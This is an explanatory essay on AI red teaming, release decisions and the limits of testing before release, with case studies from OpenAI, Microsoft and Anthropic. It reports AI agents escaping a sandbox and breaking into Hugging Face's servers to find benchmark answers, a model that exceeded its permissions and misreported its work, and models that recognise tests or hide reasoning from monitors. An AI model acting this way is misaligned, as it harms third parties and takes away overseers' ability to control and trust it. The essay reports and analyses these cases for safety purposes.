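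Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore advise product developers to assume that a model reading untrusted text could produce any output and reveal any private information it has been given. An email assistant that reads messages from strangers will probably follow a scammer's hidden instruction eventually, but the scammer gains much less if the assistant can't send anything without the user's approval.

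Making attacks harder helps less once an attack is public, because the first attacker may spend 100 hours finding a jailbreak that everyone else can copy in a minute. Quick patches are therefore valuable, even though they rarely remove the cause. Making attacks harder also does nothing about failures that need no attacker. A person who asks an image generator for "a nurse at work" gets the stereotype without trying, so a fix for bias has to change what the model generates for ordinary requests.

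## Who decides what happens after a finding?

Red teamers can recommend a repair or a later launch, but they usually can't order either. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for the most serious risks. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If a model's capabilities reach the "High" threshold, OpenAI will not release the model until it judges that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

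A good reason not to let testers decide alone is that they nearly always find failures, and if every finding blocked a release, nothing would be released. Someone has to weigh the possible harm against the model's benefits and the downsides of delaying its release. But the executives who do this are also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors, which gives them reasons to see a finding as minor.

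### The choices

After a finding, a developer can:

- repair the problem and retest before release
- restrict who can use the model or what they can do with it
- release the model and tell users about the problem
- delay the release until the model meets some condition
- withhold the model altogether

Developers often combine responses to a finding. In 2022 OpenAI both limited access to DALL·E 2 and published examples of its biases. Disclosure usually takes the least effort. It helps a business decide whether to build on a model, but does little for someone who gets a stereotyped picture and doesn't know that system cards exist.

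The case for a limited release is that some failures are too rare for a test to find. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 requests. An ordinary benchmark would almost certainly miss the failure. A preview with 100,000 requests a day would produce about 30 failures in a month, which is enough to study. A full release with ten million requests a day would produce about 3,000 in the same month.

This works only if someone notices the failures and the developer can accept 30 of them. A developer may be able to accept 30 rude replies, but not 30 sets of working instructions for a nerve agent. The preview's users may also behave differently from the public, since hand-picked artists and academics were probably less likely to misuse DALL·E 2.

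Sometimes a limited release mainly delays wider access. In 2019 OpenAI released its text model GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use the model to generate misinformation, but the full version was available by November. Techzine points out that anyone can now run far more capable models on their own hardware with no safeguards.

### The pressure to release

Many AI companies have written down conditions under which they would stop developing a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the nonprofit METR, which evaluates advanced models, lists such conditions among the features these policies share. But a company can rewrite its own policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training if its models' abilities got far ahead of its safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*,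 one executive said it made little sense for one company to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead.

OpenAI has a similar exception. The Decoder reported that the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk does not rise. Each company can defend its own exception because holding back alone may achieve little. But if every developer has one, a single careless release could loosen standards across the industry.

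Companies also face financial pressure. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* noted in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that every new ability could help justify further investment.

### Four decisions compared

| Case | The finding | Who had it | The decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The model "felt" slightly off | Some of OpenAI's expert testers | OpenAI released it | OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout ended |
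| Copilot Designer, 2023–24 | Harmless prompts could produce sexualised or violent pictures | A Microsoft engineer, who told Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft kept the product available | The engineer went public, and Microsoft blocked some prompts |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A jailbreak of disputed severity | Amazon researchers, then the US government and Anthropic | The government restricted access | The model returned after 19 days with a stricter filter |
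| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model exceeded its permissions and misreported its work | OpenAI's safety team | OpenAI withheld it | OpenAI released a successor in November |

### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered users, but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the company's mistake.

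The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and none of the tests required for a launch measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results than to the testers' vague unease, and launched the model.

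The A/B test was a poor check on this problem. It relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem in training. People often enjoy flattery, so being more flattering could raise a model's score.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

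OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and changed its rules. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch too, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and comment on them directly.

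In hindsight, the testers were clearly right. But OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine, so it's hard to know how many good launches the new rule might delay. A less disruptive response to a vague warning would be to ask the testers for examples and build a quick test from them, which might have taken only a few days in this case.

### The engineer who went public

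The GPT-4o testers at least had a place in the launch process. Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, did not work on the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, but tested it in his spare time. He found that the simple prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a picture that included a sexualised woman. Other prompts produced violent scenes or pictures of underage drinking.

According to O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, Microsoft first advised Jones to take the findings to OpenAI, whose DALL·E 3 model the product used. Jones did so, and in December 2023 posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Jones says Microsoft's lawyers demanded that the letter be removed. After contacting US senators and meeting Senate staff, Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US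 consumer protection agency, in March 2024 to ask for better safeguards.

Microsoft replied that it appreciated the testing and had recommended its internal reporting channels. But according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), Jones had already contacted the company's Office of Responsible AI and the product's senior managers without getting a satisfactory answer. Within days of the letters, the product was blocking prompts such as "pro choice" and "four twenty", which had reportedly led to some of the pictures. It could still produce images of violent car crashes and copyrighted Disney characters.

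Most of this account comes from Jones, though the new blocks suggest that Microsoft accepted at least part of the complaint. Jones also said that ChatGPT, which used the same underlying model, already had safeguards that dealt with many of these problems. If so, the technical obstacles were probably smaller than the organisational ones. OpenAI had made the model and Microsoft ran the product, so each could regard the failure as partly the other's responsibility.

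### The recall of Fable 5

Companies do not always make the final decision. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, after learning of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

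Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complaining that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying that standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases.

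That argument is strong, because no developer has shown that it can prevent every narrow jailbreak. The government's haste is still understandable. There was no agreed scale for judging how serious the jailbreak was, and if it had opened up the model's full hacking abilities, a week spent on analysis could have allowed serious harm. It is harder to explain why earlier testing counted for so little, since by Anthropic's account the government had helped red-team Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

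On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day with the new filter, which also interrupts ordinary programming more often. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to models with important new security-related abilities, to assign technical staff to help them, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. Techzine reported that OpenAI, apparently alarmed by the episode, chose a staggered release for GPT-5.6.

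### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks and gave up less often. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it sometimes continued without getting permission, used outside tools when doing so was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. In a statement reported by the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

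The good and bad results may be closely related. An agent must get past some obstacles to be useful, but if it pushes through all of them, it will eventually ignore one that was there for a reason. Jain said finding the right balance remained difficult, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI planned to investigate why the model had become worse at staying within its limits and to keep improving it.

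Unlike in the GPT-4o case, the testers could describe specific failures, and the company had already decided that such behaviour could block a launch. But withholding the new model left people using GPT-6 Astra. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated cyberattacks on its own initiative significantly more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The decision kept the public product from getting worse in this respect but did not make it safer.

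OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the company reported that the new model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, the new model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI reduced these omissions by adding instructions in its coding product. The delay seems to have done more to keep the model's actions within scope than to make it honest about its work.

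### Stopping before there is a product

A model can cause harm before it is released, so companies have also had to decide when to stop training. In August 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models for two weeks. It put its largest planned training run on hold for longer (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

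OpenAI also made stopping the default in an emergency. If its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work.

The rule was soon tested on 20 September, when a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a new system that can cut off a model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop command. This shortens the technical delay, but a person or a rule still has to trigger the command.

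By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes these reviews and the company's new use of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A review before internal use is valuable because employees may give a model access to code and company systems that no customer could. The advisory group and the board committee "may" examine the conclusions, so it is unclear how often anyone outside the ordinary chain of management does.

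Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended. No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), an otherwise mocking article, reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models, with an exemption for safety research.

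Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The two views are compatible, because a delay can set one company back considerably without slowing the whole field very much. The release pause is easier to defend on its own terms, since it ties the launch to repairing a known weakness. How strict it is will depend on how much improvement Anthropic requires.

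### When staff disagree

Some AI company employees doubt that such measures are sufficient. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' strongest unreleased models could not be released safely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two of their worries: that training that rewards models for passing tests can teach them to cheat, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted training to stop.

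Most of the sources were unnamed, so outsiders can't tell how common these views are or what evidence each person had seen. But if the models mislead their monitors, the executives deciding on a release may have less reliable test results than they think. OpenAI replied that it had adopted requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

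Staff may also disagree with their employer about whom they can tell about a finding. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

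The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI can have legitimate secrets, and an evaluator can legitimately need some of the same information. A company that wants outside scrutiny therefore has to tell its staff clearly in advance what they may share and who can approve an exception. Otherwise, careful employees will tell evaluators as little as possible.

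### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. These developers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and document the results. They must also reduce the systemic risks they find and report serious incidents. They don't need a regulator's approval before release, but the European Commission can later demand that they restrict or withdraw a model.

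The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. It adds details such as a report on each model before release and, in many cases, evaluation by independent outsiders. The four risks it singles out are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An image generator that draws every nurse as a woman would probably not trigger any of these duties.

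California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law does not set a minimum level of safety for models. It protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers, but this does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

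In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian law and the European code. Its risk assessments can draw on model evaluations, outside research, monitoring after release and incident investigations. OpenAI (2026) says that its separate Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law.

Congress has not passed a general law requiring developers to test or repair a model before release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 led to closer cooperation on testing, but Anthropic describes the common standard it wants to develop with the government as voluntary. American developers therefore have few federal duties before a release. The government can still intervene unpredictably afterwards, and the Fable 5 order shows that it can remove a model from the market within hours.

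For some uses, lawmakers have already decided. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude pictures (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A company can't defend such an app by pointing to its popularity or publishing a warning. Red teamers can still help the maker of a general image generator check whether it can be used this way, but nobody has to debate whether the result is acceptable.

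### Accountability around the red team

Most findings are much more open to dispute. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, Friedler, Singh and colleagues argue that red teaming is useful only alongside other forms of accountability. They based the brief partly on the 2023 DEF CON challenge, where more than 2,200 people tried to make eight language models fail at 21 set tasks.

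One task was to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. Of more than 2,000 submissions, more than 1,000 showed a model doing so. Everyone could agree that this was a failure. According to the brief, red teaming works much less well when people disagree about the right outcome, as they often do about fairness. The set tasks also left no room to discover kinds of failure the organisers had not thought of.

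Friedler and colleagues want developers to have the staff, money and authority for repairs in place before testing begins. Once a product is in use, people it harms should have a way to seek redress. Their brief also calls for outside access, publication of what testers find, independent audits, assessments of a system's effects on society, and public consultation. Without these, a company could use a red-team exercise as a seal of approval while ignoring its results.

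The Copilot Designer case supports the point about authority, since Jones had findings but no way to make anyone act on them. The GPT-4o case supports it less clearly, because OpenAI had the means to fix the problem and did so within days, but had misjudged the evidence beforehand. An independent reviewer might have taken the testers' unease more seriously, or might have trusted the same encouraging numbers.

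Developers have accepted part of this argument. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, though much of the testing still happens inside the companies, as Business Standard reported that November. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for standards and funding for independent evaluators, and for the government to have the power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. OpenAI has backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that federal law require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. He also wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successors.

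Critics doubt these proposals for opposite reasons. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports most of them but worries that tests and audits will not constrain companies. Anthropic wrote a safety framework for California's law alongside its existing policy, which thezvi sees as a sign that companies may give regulators one document and follow another. Evaluators have also received less access than companies promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan gives regulators great power without explaining who would oversee them, and that established companies could shape the rules to keep out competitors.

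Both objections are about enforcement. An outside evaluator who can see everything but can't delay a launch can only advise. The developers' proposals also concentrate on catastrophic risks, so they would do little for someone who types "car accident" and gets a sexualised picture, or for an employee who can't get a manager to look at the problem. In 2024 Jones asked for an independent review of how Microsoft handles reports of AI failures, which would have addressed that problem more directly.

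## What can a test before release not reach?

Before a release, testers choose the requests, play the users and often stop after a few messages. Afterwards, people use the model for purposes nobody tested, some talk to it for months, and companies connect it to real systems. Testing more prompts of the same kind does little to show how the model will behave in these situations.

### The same request from different people

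In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in to its systems. Its staff tried to analyse the attacker's commands with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the company's explanation that such filters cannot distinguish someone responding to an attack from the attacker. The staff used GLM-5.2 instead, an open-weight model that they ran themselves.

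In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that this kind of mistake is unavoidable. Their main example is phishing, where a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a malicious link. The email may look exactly like an ordinary message about a work deadline. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which is never part of the model's input. To reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

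They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the point where an attacker uses its output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of malicious sites, which work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whoever asks for them, so it is worthwhile to train a model to refuse to make them. They also think their argument applies less strongly to bias. If an image generator draws a man nearly every time it is asked for a "human being", it does so for everyone, and an auditor can measure that before release without knowing who the users will be.

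A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts many of their points but rejects the general rule. The best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the product or its surroundings. The case for protecting the model is strongest when a capability would be dangerous in almost any setting. For example, few people need help making a virus more contagious, and a single success by the wrong person could be catastrophic.

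In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that models added much to this danger. They argued that the information was already online and that the hard parts were getting materials and doing the laboratory work. Their argument has become weaker as models have improved. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that its older models could not give real help with dangerous biological research, but that its newer ones can handle far more complex scientific tasks. It has tightened its rules in response.

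Context still matters for such requests. One of Anthropic's cases concerned a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work can lead to better vaccines. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* reports that Anthropic was worried partly because the research was meant for a military institute. Anthropic blocked the work without being certain of its purpose.

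Narayanan and Kapoor assume that someone can always misuse a model. They would still have red teams test models, but to find out what attackers can do that they couldn't before and to warn the people who will have to defend against it. They would give this work to outsiders, because a developer has a reason not to test too thoroughly. If it built the most effective hacking system it could, it might have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model useful for hacking.

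### Measuring what a model adds

A red team that gets a chatbot to describe a dangerous procedure has not shown that anyone could carry it out. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complain that exercises "end as soon as harmful content appears". They want developers to measure harmful capability uplift, or how much a model increases a person's ability to do harm beyond what search engines and other ordinary tools allow.

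Their experiment needs three conditions:

1. People attempt a task without AI, but with the web and other common tools.
2. The AI attempts the same task alone.
3. People attempt it with the AI, through the interface they would really use.

The uplift ratio is the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it:

U = (people with AI) / (people alone)

If 10% of people succeed alone and 15% succeed with the model, U is 1.5. The AI-only condition shows whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the model's work.

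The ratio is easy to understand but can mislead on its own. If a model raises the success rate from 1% to 5%, U is 5 and four more people in every 100 succeed. If it raises the rate from 40% to 80%, U is only 2, but 40 more people in every 100 succeed. When people succeed only with the model, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has created a new capability. In a small trial, it could also be luck. If one of 20 people succeeds with AI and none of 20 succeeds without it, the infinite ratio is very little evidence of a new capability.

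They therefore want larger trials than developers have usually run. Missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, so a trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase. Their review found that earlier studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had problems such as too few participants and missing control groups.

Researchers cannot ethically ask people to build a weapon in a trial, so they have to use a safer task and show that performance on it predicts performance on similar tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that results on the safe task should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks, a modest requirement that could leave up to three quarters unexplained. The trials can also take months. Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating each new model's uplift from its benchmark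 scores between trials, and running another human trial when the estimate crosses a set limit.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 show how much the results depend on the comparison with people working without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes results from an exercise with two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

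These figures suggest a large increase in speed, but they are opinions about what people would have done without the model, and people who have just used a helpful tool may underestimate what they could have done alone. The submissions were also far from usable plans, as none scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agreed that the model had not reached Anthropic's next danger threshold for biology, but wanted the company to say what result would have counted as reaching it.

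### Harm that builds up over time

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) begins by acknowledging that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". A safety evaluation tests whether the model did the right thing with a given input. Inputs include requests from people who mean no harm but could be harmed themselves, such as someone asking for the right dose of a drug.

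A refusal rate is a poor measure of how well a model handles questions about suicide. A model that refused every such question would get a perfect score on a test that counted refusals, but it would give no help to people who needed it. Anthropic writes, "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). The company recommends measuring harmful answers and needless refusals together.

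Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a public safety index that measures both, and also tests whether refusals hold up under common attacks. Measuring both prevents a model from earning the top score by refusing everything. But a count of refusals can't show whether a model gave someone in crisis a good answer.

Single-prompt tests also miss requests that become harmful gradually. Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user says they want to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question sounds innocent, but together they reveal a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic has a second model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

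Failing a whole conversation for one bad answer is sensible, but it automatically makes longer conversations look worse. If a model has an independent 2% chance of giving a bad answer to each message, it will fail 2% of one-message conversations and about 13% of seven-message ones, even though its chance of failing on each message stays the same. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, generates 1,300 new conversations at each of four lengths: one, three, five and seven exchanges. To learn whether long conversations make a model's judgement worse, a researcher would have to check whether failures rise faster than this calculation predicts.

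Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared 15 models using 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations. The gap between the two sets of results varied by company. A buyer who looked only at single-prompt scores could therefore choose the wrong model for long conversations.

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) points out that many longer tests still assume the user is an attacker. Such tests would miss a lonely person who comes to depend on a chatbot without ever asking for anything forbidden. Seven exchanges are also a poor substitute for observing months of use, and tests with simulated users can't show whether a real person would lose touch with friends.

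Anthropic has started a $5 million grant programme for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. The company's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks applicants to test the product people really use and compare simulated users with real ones. As a rough guide, it suggests at least 100 different cases for complex conversations and 1,000 for single prompts. To study harm that takes months to develop, researchers would probably have to follow real users. Developers may replace a model before such a study ends, so its results would be more useful for designing the next product than for deciding whether to release the current one.

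### When a model recognises a test

Models can detect signs of a test, such as an invented company or an obstacle that seems deliberate, and some change their behaviour in response. A test before release may therefore not show how these models will behave after release.

A null result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise test prompts, and adding more prompts doesn't fix this. Suppose a model recognises half of the test prompts and always behaves well on those. A clean result on 520 prompts then provides only as much evidence as a clean result on 260 unrecognised ones. If the model recognises all of them, the test provides no evidence about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The loss of evidence could be uneven, because the most dangerous scenarios may also look the most like tests.

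Recognising a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. OpenAI found that models that often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the researchers, who would have expected better behaviour under observation. A model's behaviour seems to depend on what it believes the test is measuring. If it thinks it is being graded on persistence, it might push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the scores remained useful for comparing models.

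Anthropic checks both a model's internal activity and its written output for signs that it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

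cheema's objection is that the card offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Without that, a reader knows that the audit is less reliable than it looks but not whether it makes the model seem too safe or too dangerous. The objection is fair, and the missing comparison is a natural one to publish: how often the model misbehaved in transcripts with signs of recognition and in those without. Even that would be imperfect, because the two groups might contain different kinds of scenario.

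Anthropic has acknowledged the problem elsewhere. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, discussed in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* (2026), raised the possibility that the model would take part in harmful misuse more often in realistic conditions than the tests suggested. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

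One remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. For tasks that involve tools, another model imitates the tools' responses. Mistakes in that imitation can still reveal that the conversation is a test, and newer models may recognize a scenario as artificial when earlier ones did not. Developers therefore have to keep comparing test results with how the models behave in use.

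### When the test itself causes harm

The attack that Hugging Face was investigating came from a safety test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a vulnerability in real software into a working attack. The company wanted to find out how much its models could do at most, so it had switched off the filters that normally block such work. It ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The models could install software only through an internal server.

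OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when agents began using that server to send each other messages. In early July the agents compromised the server and caused an outage. They then exploited another, previously unknown vulnerability in it to get out of the sandbox. They were trying to find the answers to the benchmark, which they expected Hugging Face to hold.

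Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that Hugging Face uses to process datasets, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). They gained full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July.

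The victim had therefore announced the attack three days before OpenAI, the company responsible, detected it. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had earlier missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. That is reassuring about the products, but the laboratory was running a more capable model with less protection. Testers have good reasons to switch off a filter when measuring what a model can do, but they can leave monitoring on and use a separate system to stop a test that reaches the outside world.

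After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found that some had also gone wrong. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. In October, the company reported less serious incidents from testing and internal use (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). In some, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data. Several of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal.

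Anthropic has temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access, and it monitors the remaining web-search tests as they run. It has also built a test in which an agent that leaves its sandbox enters a second one, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes.

### Why protection has to start before release

The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had not been released. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes another unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them publicly on GitHub. A decision on release would have come too late to prevent either incident.

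Other risks also begin inside the company. Researchers often use versions of a model that lack its usual refusals, and an employee could misuse those versions or an intruder could steal them. Models also write much of the code that developers use to train and monitor later models. A model that quietly introduced errors into that code could affect later models long before anyone tested them for release.

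After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised stricter limits on network access, more isolated test environments and tighter control over who and what can reach its systems. It also planned regular automated attacks on its own research infrastructure, more monitoring of models' written reasoning as they work, and a central incident response team. In the following months, it also adopted pauses in training and reviews before internal use.

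California already requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, but companies can file them privately and the law sets no minimum standard for what they contain. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether the plans are any good. According to a legal expert cited in Transformer, the Hugging Face break-in would apparently not have counted as a reportable incident under California, New York or Illinois law.

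### What developers can learn after release

Monitoring lets a developer see what people really ask for. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an analyst looking at an account with hundreds of requests has much more information than a model deciding whether to answer one of them.

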